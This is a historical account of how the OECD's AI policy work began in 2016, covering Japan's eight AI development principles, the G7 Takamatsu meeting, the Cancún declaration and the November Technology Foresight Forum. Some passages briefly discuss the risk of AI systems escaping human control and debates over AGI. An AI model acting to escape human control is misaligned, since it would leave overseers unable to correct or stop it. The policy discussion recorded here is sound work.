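# The OECD's first agenda on artificial intelligence: Takamatsu, Cancún and the 2016 Technology Foresight Forum

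## The OECD's digital committee and Japan's AI proposal, to April 2016

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. In early 2016 it had 34 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. It mainly produces statistics, compares national policies, and hosts governments as they negotiate common standards. In May 2019 its Council adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence containing the OECD AI Principles, the first AI principles that a group of governments had agreed on. The work that led to the Recommendation began in 2016, when an OECD committee took up AI as a policy subject. Japan had proposed its own principles that spring and wanted the OECD involved.

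Delegates from the OECD's member governments meet in committees, which sit below a Council where every member country has a seat. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) handled digital policy. Its delegates set the programme and approved the results, while the OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, did most of the research and writing. The staff who did this work were in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which Andrew Wyckoff directed in 2016.

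A ministerial declaration is adopted by ministers at a meeting. It sets out the signatories' general aims and has no legal force. A Council Recommendation has no legal force either, but the countries that adhere to it are expected to do their best to follow it, and the responsible committee normally reports to the Council on their progress. The AI Principles are part of a Recommendation. The text OECD ministers adopted at Cancún in June 2016 is a declaration, and it does not mention AI by name.

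The OECD had written rules for computing before. Its 1980 privacy guidelines were a Recommendation with eight basic principles, including limits on collecting personal data and accountability for whoever controls it. Legislators in many countries, including Japan, later drew on them. Security guidelines followed in 1992; the Council rewrote them in 2002 and replaced them in 2015. These guidelines were an obvious model for anyone who wanted international rules on AI, because governments with very different legal systems could accept a short list of general principles while the technology was still changing.

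### Two study groups and the idea of AI networking

Japan's proposal came from its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications. In February 2015 the ministry's research institute set up a study group under Jun Murai, a dean at Keio University, to consider the future of increasingly intelligent information technology. The group released its conclusions on 30 June 2015, along with an English abstract, MIC's *Report 2015* (2015). Most members thought that by 2045 AI might surpass people in some respects but would not match human intelligence as a whole, including physical and social abilities. They thought superintelligence might appear later.

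They listed five issues that needed immediate work. The last was an "Impact Study" and a "Risk Study", which they wanted the world's nations to carry out together. The first is a call for policies that maximise benefits and mitigate harms in the English abstract, but a call for principles of research and development in MIC's later Japanese documents. That item grew into the Takamatsu proposal.

A second, larger group took it up. MIC announced the group on 27 January 2016 and it first met on 2 February, according to MIC's slides on its work, *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016). Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and Murai became adviser. The deputy chair was Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, who presented the principles in Paris that November. The 36 members included lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as engineers. The group's original name referred to assessing the impact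 of intelligent technology, but at its second meeting it adopted a name usually translated as the Conference on Networking among AIs.

The change of name followed a decision about the subject. In their interim report of 15 April, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), the members define "AI networking" as the building and improvement of information and communication networks that have AI as a component. They expected it to pass through four stages:

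1. An AI helps people on its own, perhaps over the internet, without coordinating with other AIs.
2. AIs form networks with one another, and parts of society begin to adjust automatically. Roadside sensors and servers, for instance, help to pass data about the road surface to the self-driving cars coming up behind.
3. AI network systems extend people's physical and mental abilities, through brain-machine interfaces among other things.
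4. People and AI network systems coexist, with the systems all around them and indispensable to daily life.

The members also attached risks to the stages. For the first, which was already under way, they listed accidents, crime, privacy violations and opaque algorithms. In the second, many different AIs would share a network and might produce events that nobody intended. For the third, they listed threats to human dignity and autonomy. They placed the more alarming risks, loss of human control and the manipulation of democratic processes, only in the fourth and last stage.

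Oddly, the definition makes a single powerful AI of interest mainly as part of a network. The members defended this on practical grounds, arguing that most AI could technically connect to a network and that the rest probably would in time. The definition also puts AI clearly within the responsibilities of a telecommunications ministry, which MIC probably welcomed.

The group presented economic benefits as well as risks. Its main figure was ¥121 trillion, which The Japan Times reported before the Takamatsu meeting as the expected economic return in Japan by 2045. More precisely, the figure is the additional annual output in 2045 over a baseline forecast, and it covers the internet of things, big data and robots as well as AI. The Mitsubishi Research Institute derived it from interviews with as few as five experts per sector, whose answers implied a range of ¥44 trillion to ¥188 trillion. It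 is best read as an indication of how much Japan hoped to gain from the technology.

### The eight principles

The interim report ends with fourteen tasks for immediate attention, the first of which concerns principles for AI research and development. The members proposed using the OECD's privacy and security guidelines as a reference and working towards a framework that developers everywhere could consult. One member wanted a balance of accelerator, steering wheel and brakes. Others worried that the principles could affect competition or be technically impossible to implement.

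The OECD may have influenced the Takamatsu proposal more than the members' general acknowledgement suggests. In a footnote, the members cite an October 2015 talk by Fumio Shimpo, a Keio law professor and member of the group, who had proposed eight principles for robot law modelled on the OECD's eight privacy principles of 1980. They cite the talk again under five of their eight headings, though they do not claim to have taken the number eight from it.

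At Takamatsu, the ministers received a single sheet in English, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It gives each principle one line. The table paraphrases those lines and adds some detail from the interim report that the sheet leaves out.

| Principle | Meaning in the Takamatsu handout | Some of the detail in the interim report |
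|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves | Avoid black-box algorithms; find ways to record behaviour |
| User assistance | The system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose | Nudges and sensible defaults; design for people of all abilities |
| Controllability | Humans can control the system | Emergency stops; limits on network access; the choice of goals and reward functions |
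| Security | The system is robust and dependable | Resistance to cyberattack, interference with sensors and physical attack |
| Safety | The system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Keep inherent hazards to the minimum |
| Privacy | The system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties | Protection for private space, personal data and biological data, including brain data |
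| Ethics | Those who research and develop networked AI respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Ways to build ethics into machines; care in linking brains with AI |
| Accountability | Researchers and developers answer to users and other stakeholders | Provide information and talk with those concerned |

The wording of the eight principles varies more than the table suggests. The handout uses "ensuring" for transparency, controllability and security, but the weaker "giving consideration" for user assistance, safety and privacy. A developer would therefore have to ensure human control but only consider how to avoid injuring people. The Japanese text makes the same distinction, so it did not arise in translation. None of the eight principles deals with unfairness such as discrimination or biased data, although the interim report does mention fair competition between companies.

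The proposal comes closest to the literature on AI safety in its principle of controllability. The interim report divides control into limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it is motivated to do, and cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for both. The members also used the research priorities of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. A minister reading the handout would have seen only one line on this principle, about human control.

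The sheet says that discussion of an international guideline needs to begin, with reference to the OECD's guidelines on privacy, security "and so on", and that AI developers would take the result into account. *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), published in The Nation two weeks before the meeting, reported that the Japanese government wanted international rules that developers would have to follow. The sheet contains no such obligation, and the OECD guidelines it cited were not legally binding either.

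### Takamatsu: what the ministers said and what they signed

The G7 ministers responsible for information and communication technology (ICT) met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, for the first time in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the meeting. AI was topical because Google's program AlphaGo had recently beaten a Go grandmaster, but it was one item among many. The timetable in MIC's June report on the meeting, *G7香川高松・情報通信大臣会合（伊勢志摩サミット・関係閣僚会合）報告* (2016), allows three hours and forty minutes in total for the ministers' sessions. Two international organisations sent observers. The attendance list on MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting* page names Houlin Zhao for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and Andrew Wyckoff for the OECD. Wyckoff, whose directorate served CDEP,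 was therefore present when Japan made its proposal.

Takaichi distributed the eight principles and asked for an international discussion. In its final report, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), the study group writes that she asked the G7 countries to examine the effects of AI networking on society and the economy, with help from the OECD and other international organisations, and to discuss principles for developing AI. According to the group, the other countries agreed.

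MIC's June report gives the same account. Takaichi had been a little more cautious after the first day, when, as The Japan Times reported, she spoke of general support for her call for further discussion. The June report describes the countries as reaching consensus (*itchi*) on opposing unjustified demands to store data locally, and the declaration they adopted includes a sentence to that effect. On AI, the report describes the other countries as expressing support (*sandō*) for a Japanese proposal. That support was for starting a discussion, and nothing in either report suggests that anyone endorsed the eight principles themselves.

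The three adopted texts, a charter, a joint declaration and an annex to the declaration, contain even less about AI. By the study group's account, the relevant part of the charter concerns new technologies in general. In the Joint Declaration, the G7 (2016) ministers name AI once, in paragraph 27 of 34, in a list with the internet of things, big data analytics, 5G and robotics. They reaffirm their commitment to encouraging research on such technologies and plan to take the wider social and economic implications into account "while remaining technology neutral". That phrase fits poorly with Japan's plan, since a guideline for AI developers would single out one technology for special rules, which a technology-neutral policy avoids. The declaration does not mention principles for AI. It looks forward to the OECD's ministerial meeting in Cancún but does not connect that meeting to AI.

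The only reference to the principles is in the annex, where G7 governments listed projects on which they would welcome partners, such as Britain's 5G research centre and France's programme for start-ups. In one entry, which does not mention the OECD, Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed joint study of services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. They said they would share information on "possible principles in development of networked AI" and on its social and economic effects.

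MIC's Japanese summary of the annex, however, lists the partners in the AI work as Japan, Germany and the OECD, leaving out Italy and adding the OECD. Haste could explain the omission, but the addition looks deliberate, because the summary also pairs Japan with the OECD on common measures of cyber risk, and Takaichi named the same three partners in public. Japan may have had an understanding with the Secretariat that could not go into a list of offers by G7 members, since the OECD attended the meeting only as an observer. The published documents do not show whether it did, but they at least show whom MIC expected to work with.

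Takaichi set out those expectations at the closing press conference on 30 April, transcribed in full in MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). In her opening statement she said she wanted the G7 to lead, and to work with the OECD, the ITU and other organisations both on assessing AI's impact and on writing development principles. She wanted industry and academia to take part as well as governments. Later a reporter from the broadcaster NHK asked what Japan would do to carry the results forward. Her answer, which did not mention the ITU, described "Japan, Germany, and OECD taking the leading role" in the assessment and promised concrete achievements in time for the next ministers' meeting, in Italy in 2017.

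Seven other heads of delegation spoke before the questions began, including those of Germany and Italy, Japan's two partners in the annex. They talked about connectivity, data flows, privacy and the internet of things, and none of them mentioned AI.

Ed Vaizey, the British minister for the digital economy, gave the warmest support, though only because a Kyodo News reporter asked him about the eight principles at the host's press conference. He called Japan's approach "very sensible", said that the meeting had pushed AI up the British government's agenda, and hoped to work with Japan on refining the principles. His answer did not commit Britain to anything, and Britain had not joined the AI entry in the annex. Still, Vaizey accepted the idea of ethical principles for AI research and its applications, which goes further than anything in the Joint Declaration.

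Japan made a public request at Takamatsu, with the responsible OECD director present, and had a draft that others could react to. No text from the meeting gave the OECD a task, and the G7 could not have given CDEP one, since the committee's own delegates set its programme. People who were later involved have tended to rate Japan's contribution highly. Jerry Sheehan of the OECD told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the organisation's AI work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", and a later G7 text credits the Takamatsu meeting with initiating the debate. Sheehan was probably being somewhat courteous to a Japanese magazine, but the dates fit his claim.

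Japan continued its own work on AI principles. By 2 June 2016 the cabinet had included the search for internationally recognised principles in both its IT strategy and its growth strategy, and MIC's own draft guidelines followed in 2017. The study group's final report, published on 20 June 2016, just before the ministers met in Cancún, has a short entry on the OECD. According to this entry, CDEP planned to spend 2017 and 2018 identifying the benefits of digitalisation, including AI, and the related policy questions.

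## Cancún, June 2016: a digital declaration that does not name AI

The OECD held its Ministerial Meeting on the Digital Economy in Cancún, Mexico, from 21 to 23 June 2016, less than eight weeks after Takamatsu. It was the third such meeting, after Ottawa in 1998, on electronic commerce, and Seoul in 2008, on the future of the internet economy. Ministers use these rare meetings to set the direction of the OECD's digital work for years ahead. If OECD members had already agreed by mid-2016 that AI was a priority, Cancún would have been the obvious place to announce it.

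The meeting had four themes: internet openness and innovation, global connectivity, trust, and jobs and skills. The transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum* (2015) shows that an OECD speaker had listed them in November 2015, five months before Japan made its proposal. Eight panels covered subjects such as the Internet of Things, the convergence of networks, privacy and security, and skills, but none was about AI. The OECD's *Public session* (2022), the programme for its meeting of digital ministers in December 2022, lists AI and emerging technologies as one of four themes.

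Most of the preparation was over before Takamatsu. CDEP met from 29 March to 1 April 2016 and agreed on the direction of the background papers, which had been in preparation for two years. It also had a draft of the declaration. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that commented on the papers, listed rural broadband, compatible data protection rules, trust in the Internet of Things, and job quality among the subjects planned for the committee's 2017–18 programme, but did not mention AI. The committee approved several of the papers on 13 May, two weeks after Takamatsu, so delegates still had a small chance to add something on AI.

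### What the ministers promised

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Declaration on the Digital Economy* (2016) on 23 June. Its signatories are the European Union and 42 countries, made up of all 34 OECD members at the time and eight non-members, including Argentina, Egypt and Indonesia. Australia adhered later, on 7 November. The text, which consists of a preamble, nine commitments, five areas for joint work and two closing requests to the OECD, does not mention AI.

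A reader would expect to find AI in the fourth commitment, where the ministers promise to embrace the opportunities of emerging technologies "such as" the Internet of Things, cloud computing, data analytics and the digital transformation of manufacturing. They also promise to address the economic and social effects of these technologies and to assess whether existing policies, regulations and global standards are appropriate. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a government could fairly have argued that AI belonged on it.

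The ministers knew the term, since all seven G7 countries signed at Cancún and their ministers had included AI in a similar list at Takamatsu. "Data analytics" may have seemed close enough, because much of what people called AI in 2016 was machine learning, which uses data to find patterns and make predictions.

Two other passages overlap with Japan's plan but do not mention AI. In the fifth commitment, on security and privacy, the ministers promise to promote accountability and transparency, which are also the names of two of Japan's eight principles. In the preamble, they praise five existing Recommendations, including those on privacy and digital security, as a "robust foundation" for policy. Japan had taken its models from those two fields. The ministers did not ask the OECD to write any new Recommendation, on AI or otherwise.

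The general clauses were more useful for later work on AI. The ministers agreed to study how digital transformation was affecting society and the whole world economy, and to examine how national policies could respond. They invited the OECD to develop its digital work further and called on it to keep supplying the "strong evidence and the innovative analysis" they needed. A study of AI fits easily under any of these clauses, but so does a study of almost any other digital technology, so they are poor evidence that the ministers had AI in mind.

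### AI in the preparations and at the meeting

The Secretariat did have views on AI at the time. Andrew Wyckoff, the director who attended Takamatsu, and Alistair Nolan, a senior policy analyst in his directorate, gave a joint interview in April 2016 while preparing for Cancún. Nolan expected AI to become one of the core technologies of industrial production in the coming decades. He expected robots to work more closely with people, and software to be able to interpret some human emotions.

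Wyckoff was more measured. He saw "a little bit of hype" and thought AI would take longer than people expected, despite its success at Go and its use in automated vehicles. He expected it to displace routine jobs, particularly medium-skill ones in manufacturing, but thought new occupations would appear in time. He worried that digital technologies could move too fast for the policies governments use to manage economic change.

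Both men were answering an interviewer who had brought up AI. Wyckoff described the four themes of the Cancún programme without mentioning AI, and within the infrastructure theme he emphasised the Internet of Things most. Nolan planned to follow the meeting with a conference in Sweden and a book, both on new production technologies. They discussed AI almost entirely in terms of production and jobs, and neither brought up principles for its developers.

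The background reports contain a little more about AI. Spiezia (2016), in *New Markets and New Jobs*, cites studies suggesting that AI and big data could soon allow machines to do a large proportion of existing jobs, but also newer OECD work that found a smaller effect. Spiezia argues that machines will not necessarily take over all the work they can do. Computers could already do most of a bank clerk's work, for example, but many people would rather negotiate a loan with a human being. Spiezia also considers who would own the robots and where people would get an income if machines did all the work, but advises governments to concentrate for now on unemployment and low incomes.

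*The Internet of Things* (Hernández, 2016) comes closest to Japan's idea of AI networking. It describes AI as part of a larger system of sensors, communications, cloud computing and data analytics, whose combination will lead to autonomous machines. A hypothetical example set in 2025 follows a new device from design to delivery. Machine learning algorithms identify the robots and tools that can assemble it most efficiently, then compare sensor data with simulations to improve the process as it runs. People supervise the manufacturing but do not work on the line, and self-driving trucks take the product away.

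Hernández worries about such systems mainly because they can be hacked or expose personal data. In 2015, for instance, researchers took remote control of a Jeep and interfered with its brakes and engine. Hernández does not give the same attention to the possibility that an AI system might behave in ways its developers did not intend, which Japan's study group had taken up that spring. The recommendations in the executive summary cover technical standards, radio spectrum, internet addresses, security and skills, and none deals with AI separately. The executive summary of a third report, *Stimulating Digital Innovation for Growth and Inclusiveness* (Reimsbach-Kounatze, 2016), discusses data at length but does not name AI.

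Little in the published record connects Japan's part in the meeting with its proposal at Takamatsu. *OECD Ministerial On Internet Wraps Up* (Ermert, 2016) reports only one Japanese request to the OECD. Junji Suzuki, from Japan's economy ministry, wanted the organisation to analyse how countries regulate commercial drone flights, because Japan had to reform its own rules. The AI proposal belonged to a different ministry, MIC, which may have promoted it privately in Cancún. In any case, the proposal mainly needed the support of the committee's delegates.

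### What the advisory bodies asked for

Four advisory bodies represent outside interests in the OECD's digital work: business (BIAC), trade unions (TUAC), the internet's technical community (ITAC) and civil society (CSISAC). Of their main statements on Cancún, only CSISAC's mentions AI by name.

On the last day, CSISAC (2016) thanked the ministers for recognising human rights but said the declaration did not sufficiently address the threats to them. CSISAC cited "the use of artificial intelligence for secretive decisions" about people's rights and freedoms, and the rise of the Internet of Things, as reasons for the OECD to focus on new problems. It also wanted all data processing to be checked systematically for results that might discriminate against groups such as poor people, migrants or people with disabilities.

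The complaint about secrecy overlaps with the transparency principle that Japan had proposed in April, but none of Japan's eight principles corresponds to the demand about discrimination. CSISAC did not propose AI principles, however, and AI takes up only part of one sentence in its statement.

In its *Main Business Messages and Recommendations to the Cancun Ministerial* (2016), the business group BIAC lists cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things as the emerging technologies and advises governments to avoid laws that impede the benefits of innovation. A longer background note by BIAC (2016) does mention IBM's Watson, one of the best-known AI systems of the time, which was helping to recommend treatments from medical research and patient records, but presents it as an example of analytics. BIAC also warned in the note that the more specifically a policy is drafted, the sooner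 it is likely to become obsolete. That argument would count against detailed rules for AI developers, but much less against a short list of general principles.

The trade unions were concerned about automation but did not name AI. According to TUAC's *Outcomes of the OECD Ministerial and Trade Union Forum*, they called themselves "techno-pragmatists" and wanted training, labour market programmes and workers' rights to accompany technological change. They also objected to the misuse of data and the concentration of market power. The technical community was more worried about governments. ITAC's *Key messages to the OECD Ministerial on the Digital Economy* (2016) complained that fear and distrust influenced some official decisions about the internet, and defended people's freedom to innovate without asking permission. Its first priority was connecting the more than half of the world's population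 still offline.

The Cancún declaration did not propose AI principles, so these groups did not have to take a position. Such a proposal would probably have divided them, with business and the technical community wary of new restrictions and the unions and civil society asking for safeguards.

### The follow-up session in December

The OECD reviewed the meeting with all four bodies in December 2016 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations conference held in Mexico that year. In the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2016* (2016), Anders Hektor of the Swedish government says the declaration had been surprisingly easy to agree on. An audience member who had been involved with the ministerials since Ottawa says this was because almost every government and most companies had made a conscious effort to avoid the "big, hairy problems".

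This speaker's examples were cross-border data storage, surveillance, copyright and access to data for law enforcement, but not AI. The declaration more likely omits AI because the themes and the first draft were older than Japan's proposal, and because the phrase "data analytics" already covered part of the subject.

Near the end of the session, one speaker brought up AI. The speaker is unnamed in the transcript, but the rest of the speech matches the views attributed to Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC in the session's official report. The speaker noted that the OECD had already started to look at the effects of AI, and thought this more tailored approach was a good way forward after the broad discussion of digitalisation. The committee had already held its forum on AI by then, so the remark is not evidence that the work began at Cancún. The official report, *OECD Open Forum on “Reporting on the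 Cancun Ministerial 2016”* (Porciuncula, 2016), lists jobs, trust and connectivity among the key issues, but not AI.

### Did the OECD's AI work begin at Cancún?

Cancún's strongest link to the OECD's AI agenda is a project that followed the meeting. According to Ermert, Wyckoff told the press at the meeting that the declaration had given the OECD two concrete tasks, which were to collect better data on the digital economy and to use its expertise in fields such as tax, trade and transport to prepare policies for the digital era. The second task matches a project on digital transformation planned for 2017 and 2018, which Mexico's representative at the December session described as a way of implementing the declaration. In a January 2017 flyer for the project, the OECD (2017) named AI, along with machine learning and big data analytics, as a development that policymakers had to deal with.

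But the idea for the project predated Cancún. In the April interview, Wyckoff had said it was already circulating among the OECD's members, who were due to discuss it in Paris at the beginning of June. AI also seems to have been in the committee's programme for 2017 and 2018 before the declaration, since MIC's study group had reported this three days earlier. Public Knowledge had not mentioned AI when it described the same programme after the meeting that ended on 1 April. Its list was only a selection, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that AI was added to the programme between April and June, the period in which the Takamatsu meeting took place.

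The OECD's own later accounts also give Cancún no part in the work on AI:

- In its February 2017 summary of the AI forum, the OECD gave examples of governments and institutions that were making AI a priority. They included MIC, the G7 meeting of April 2016, the White House and the British Parliament, but not the OECD's own ministerial.
- Perset and Nishigata (2018), in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for parliamentarians, began the list of past work with the November 2016 forum.
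- An OECD timeline from October 2019, in AISIS's *Outcomes of the Policy Session* (2019), starts with the G7 meeting in Japan and goes on to the OECD's events of 2016 and 2017. The slides come from a conference in Mexico City, where a reference to Cancún would have been an easy courtesy to the hosts.

Slides have little room, so one omission would mean nothing, but these lists matter more because OECD staff readily credited Cancún with other things. The *Digital Economy Outlook* (OECD, 2017) states that members set their objectives for digital transformation there. *Measuring the Internet of Things*, by Montagnier, Russo and Spiezia, even traces its work to a mandate in the declaration to measure the effects of the Internet of Things on growth, employment and education needs. The declaration asks only for better digital statistics in general, and the more detailed wording closely resembles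 a suggestion for further work in the background report by Hernández. Staff could have read a mandate for AI into the same general clauses, but their timelines trace that work to Takamatsu or to the November forum.

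## The Technology Foresight Forum on AI, November 2016

OECD staff usually date the start of their AI work to the 2016 Technology Foresight Forum. CDEP had organised these forums since 2005 to hear from outside speakers about one new technology at a time. The OECD's event page lists cloud computing (2009), information technology and green growth (2010), big data (2012) and the Internet of Things (2014) among the earlier themes. By 2016 the forum took place every two years, and the committee's delegates chose the theme.

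Ministers at Cancún included three of these themes in their list of emerging technologies: cloud computing, the Internet of Things and big data, which they called "data analytics". Holding a forum on a topic seems to have been a normal way to get it onto the committee's list. AI had not yet had a forum, which may be another reason the declaration does not mention it.

According to the event page, the delegates chose AI "with strong support" from MIC. Neither that page nor the OECD's later summary dates the choice or mentions a debate, so it is unclear whether the delegates considered other technologies or whether any government objected. They most likely chose AI in the spring or early summer of 2016, when it also seems to have entered the committee's work programme.

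According to a November 2016 paper by MIC staff, Japan presented the Takamatsu results to the OECD ministers at Cancún in June and again called for international discussion of AI's effects and of principles for its development.

### The meeting of 17 November

The forum lasted half a day at the OECD Conference Centre in Paris. Jörgen Abild Andersen, the chair of CDEP, chaired the forum and moderated the discussions. It had three sessions between Andrew Wyckoff's welcome and the closing remarks. Five speakers described the technology and its uses, Yuko Harayama of Japan's Cabinet Office spoke alone by video from Tokyo about AI and society, and five more speakers discussed public policy.

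Four of the eleven speakers worked for IBM, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which had founded the Partnership on AI, an industry body for research and public discussion, with Amazon seven weeks earlier. Three speakers were Japanese: Harayama, Susumu Hirano and Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University. The others were Yves Demazeau of the French research organisation CNRS, the consultant Olivier Ezratty, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, and Cyrus Hodes of The Future Society, a think tank at Harvard's Kennedy School. Jobs and rights took up much of the discussion, but no trade union or civil society group had a speaker, though three members of CSISAC attended.

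The main record of the forum is the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), which the Secretariat issued in February after the speakers had reviewed it. It describes each talk separately but attributes most of the general discussion to "participants", so readers often cannot tell who held a view or how many shared it.

Speakers spent much of the first session describing products. Lynette Webb explained that Google Translate now used machine learning for eight language pairs and translated whole sentences instead of single words. Jonathan Sage said that IBM preferred the term "augmented intelligence" because its systems were meant to support human judgement. Demazeau thought the media paid too much attention to deep learning. He wanted investment in all branches of AI and considered France and the European Union to be lagging behind.

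### Transparency, ethics and liability

Transparency was one of the day's strongest themes. Participants were most concerned about algorithms that make decisions affecting people or that handle critical infrastructure. They wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them, and to question both the inference and any decision based on it.

They were less sure how far this could go. Webb pointed to a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people could understand it. Some participants preferred to speak of "explainability", since machine-generated code was quickly becoming too complex for humans to decode. Publishing a system's workings is of little use if nobody can follow them, whereas an explanation only has to give the reasons for a particular result. But an explanation can be wrong, and nobody can check it without some access to the system.

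Kurosaka's answer was "reasonable transparency", a framework in which users and experts would work together to clarify which conditions count as ordinary and which as extraordinary. His slides do not define "reasonable".

Several parties could claim credit for this theme. Transparency came first among Japan's eight principles, and Sage named algorithmic transparency as one of IBM's four policy priorities. *OECD Meetings* (2016), the civil society group CSISAC's account of the committee's session that month, describes the group as "instrumental" in introducing the term into the committee's work on AI. Japan, industry and civil society all favoured transparency, so it was probably the easiest principle to agree on, at least before it had to be defined.

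"Ethics by design" was vaguer still. Demazeau used it to mean adapting an AI agent's specifications to the setting where people would use it, while respecting cultural and religious differences. Other AI researchers at the forum wanted companies to build in the rules that societies had already made. There was a call for more discussion of what this would mean in practice, especially across borders, because ethics and the laws that codify it are often national.

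In her talk, Bryson defined ethics as the way a society defines and governs itself, and argued that AI's place in society was something to decide, not a fact for science to discover. On that view, engineers can build a society's rules into a system, but they have no special authority to choose them.

Bryson also warned that AI reflects the prejudices as well as the knowledge in its data. Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft said that Europeans tended to discuss AI ethics in terms of privacy and fundamental rights, while people elsewhere paid more attention to discrimination. She presented six aims from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, including guarding against bias. Japan's principles had no equivalent to that aim.

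Participants agreed that AI could not usefully be a legal person or bear responsibility for its decisions. They cited Google, which had said it would accept liability for its self-driving cars. Bryson recommended the Principles of Robotics, published by the EPSRC, a British research council. The principles treat robots as ordinary products that should comply with existing law, have a clear legal owner and not exploit vulnerable users by seeming human. Bryson feared that companies could use legal personhood for robots to escape liability and avoid tax. The OECD's summary does not record anyone arguing the opposite.

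### Jobs, inequality and control of the technology

Ezratty pointed out that predictions about jobs varied widely. He expected repetitive work to be most at risk, and gave doctors as an example along with cashiers, drivers and accountants. Hodes asked whether AI would bring a wave of creative destruction, in which new industries replace old ones, or mass unemployment. He worried that low-skill jobs would replace medium- and high-skill ones, and wanted governments to consider a universal income.

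Bryson doubted that AI would create unemployment at all. In her view, AI reduces the differences between workers, so employers can hire people with fewer skills. She also thought that people who earn money tend to spend it, which creates new kinds of work. She expected redistribution to be the larger problem, as inequality worsened.

Bryson and Hodes both expected less reward for skill and a greater need for redistribution, but only Hodes thought mass unemployment was a serious possibility. Bryson's argument about spending is the weaker part of her case, because rich people generally spend a smaller share of their income than poor people do. If AI concentrates income as much as she feared, it could reduce the demand she expected to create new jobs.

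She raised a tax problem that nobody else seems to have mentioned. People who use digital services supply information to companies that pay tax in at most one country, and often pay little there. The users receive information in return, and governments find this exchange hard to tax because neither side of it has a clear price.

Concentration of control came up repeatedly. Hodes described a global winner-take-all race with a first-mover advantage. Participants feared that a few companies and governments with abundant data and money would get most of the benefits. They also expected AI to displace workers in developing countries while developed countries held most of the technology, patents and data.

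Webb replied, in effect, that Google gave away TensorFlow, its machine learning software, and sold trained models and computing through its cloud service. Kutterer likewise thought the cloud would make AI affordable to everyone. Free software helps smaller developers, but it does not give them Google's data, and renting computing power from a large company leaves them dependent on that company.

### AGI and loss of control

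On the event page, the OECD distinguished applied AI, which covered most existing systems and most research, from a hypothetical AGI "in a more distant future", and restricted the forum to applied AI. The discussion went beyond applied AI because several participants felt that policymakers could not ignore the possibility of AGI. The summary does not name them, but Hodes may have been one, since he spoke of risks to security "and even humanity".

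Bryson called AGI a myth and gave two reasons. The first was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting possibilities. An agent that can choose among 100 actions at every step has 10,000 possible two-step plans and 10²⁰ possible ten-step plans, which is more than any system can search. The second was that people design an AI system's architecture, which limits the system to actions that make sense for its purpose.

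The first argument rules out a machine that considers every option. But the OECD had defined AGI as general intelligent action "like a human being", and human beings cannot consider every option either. Bryson explained that people cope by passing on solutions once somebody has found them, and that machine learning now mines those solutions from human culture. If so, machines may be able to avoid the search problem much as people do. The second argument depends on what developers choose to build, so it offers little reassurance about a developer who wants a general system.

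Bryson (2018) held to her view in *living with agi*, describing the belief in AGI that she had encountered at a meeting on AI and law as "mostly magical thinking" because it assumed infinite computing power for free. That is a fair objection to anyone who assumes this, but the case for AGI can be made without that assumption.

Kurosaka described the danger without relying on AGI. His slides, which Hirano later attached to his report, list "risks of control loss", in which an AI network system runs away and becomes difficult or impossible for humans to control. They group this risk with hacking and network failure as ways a system might not function properly. A separate entry on human dignity mentions the collapse of human-centred values through a "technological singularity". MIC's study group had expected loss of control only in the last of its four stages, so Kurosaka was not describing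 an immediate danger either.

The OECD's summary included very little of this. It mentions his general category of functions "not working appropriately" but omits the singularity and the risk of losing control of AI systems. The summary does list controllability among Japan's principles, and Harayama wanted AI to be controllable, with "off switches" for people who preferred not to use it.

### Hirano's driverless car on a bridge

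In his talk, Hirano illustrated how the eight principles apply with the example of a driverless car on a bridge that must either minimise casualties or protect its occupants. He had shown a diagram of the problem, based on an article by Clive Thompson in WIRED, to a MIC subcommittee nine days earlier (Hirano, 2016, *AI-NW研究開発８原則とロボット工学３原則*).

Suppose the car has one occupant and there are five people in its path. It can continue and kill the five, or swerve and kill its occupant. The car's software counts the expected deaths for each option, multiplying an occupant's death by a weight, *w*, and chooses the option with the lower total. The total is 5 for continuing and *w* for swerving, so the car swerves if *w* is 1 and continues if *w* is greater than 5.

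The transparency principle in MIC's final report of June 2016 calls for a transparent evaluation function, here the scoring rule, and for records of the system's behaviour. An investigator of the crash could therefore find out the value of *w*, what the sensors had detected and which options the car had compared. That would show whether the car had protected its occupant because of the scoring rule or because its sensors had missed the other people.

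The principle does not determine what *w* should be, because a car that always protects its occupant and one that always minimises deaths could be equally transparent. It also leaves open whether the manufacturer, the owner or the legislature should set the value. The other principles do not settle the matter either. The safety principle, for example, covers both users and third parties without ranking them.

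Takehiro Ohya, a law professor on the subcommittee Hirano chaired, also objected on 8 November that humans cannot solve the bridge problem either, and that demanding a solution from AI could hold back its development. According to MIC's minutes, he thought the principles should instead ensure that somebody takes responsibility for the harm afterwards. Transparency helps with that, because a court needs to know what happened. Hirano's example is therefore more useful as an argument for keeping good records than as a guide to how the car should behave.

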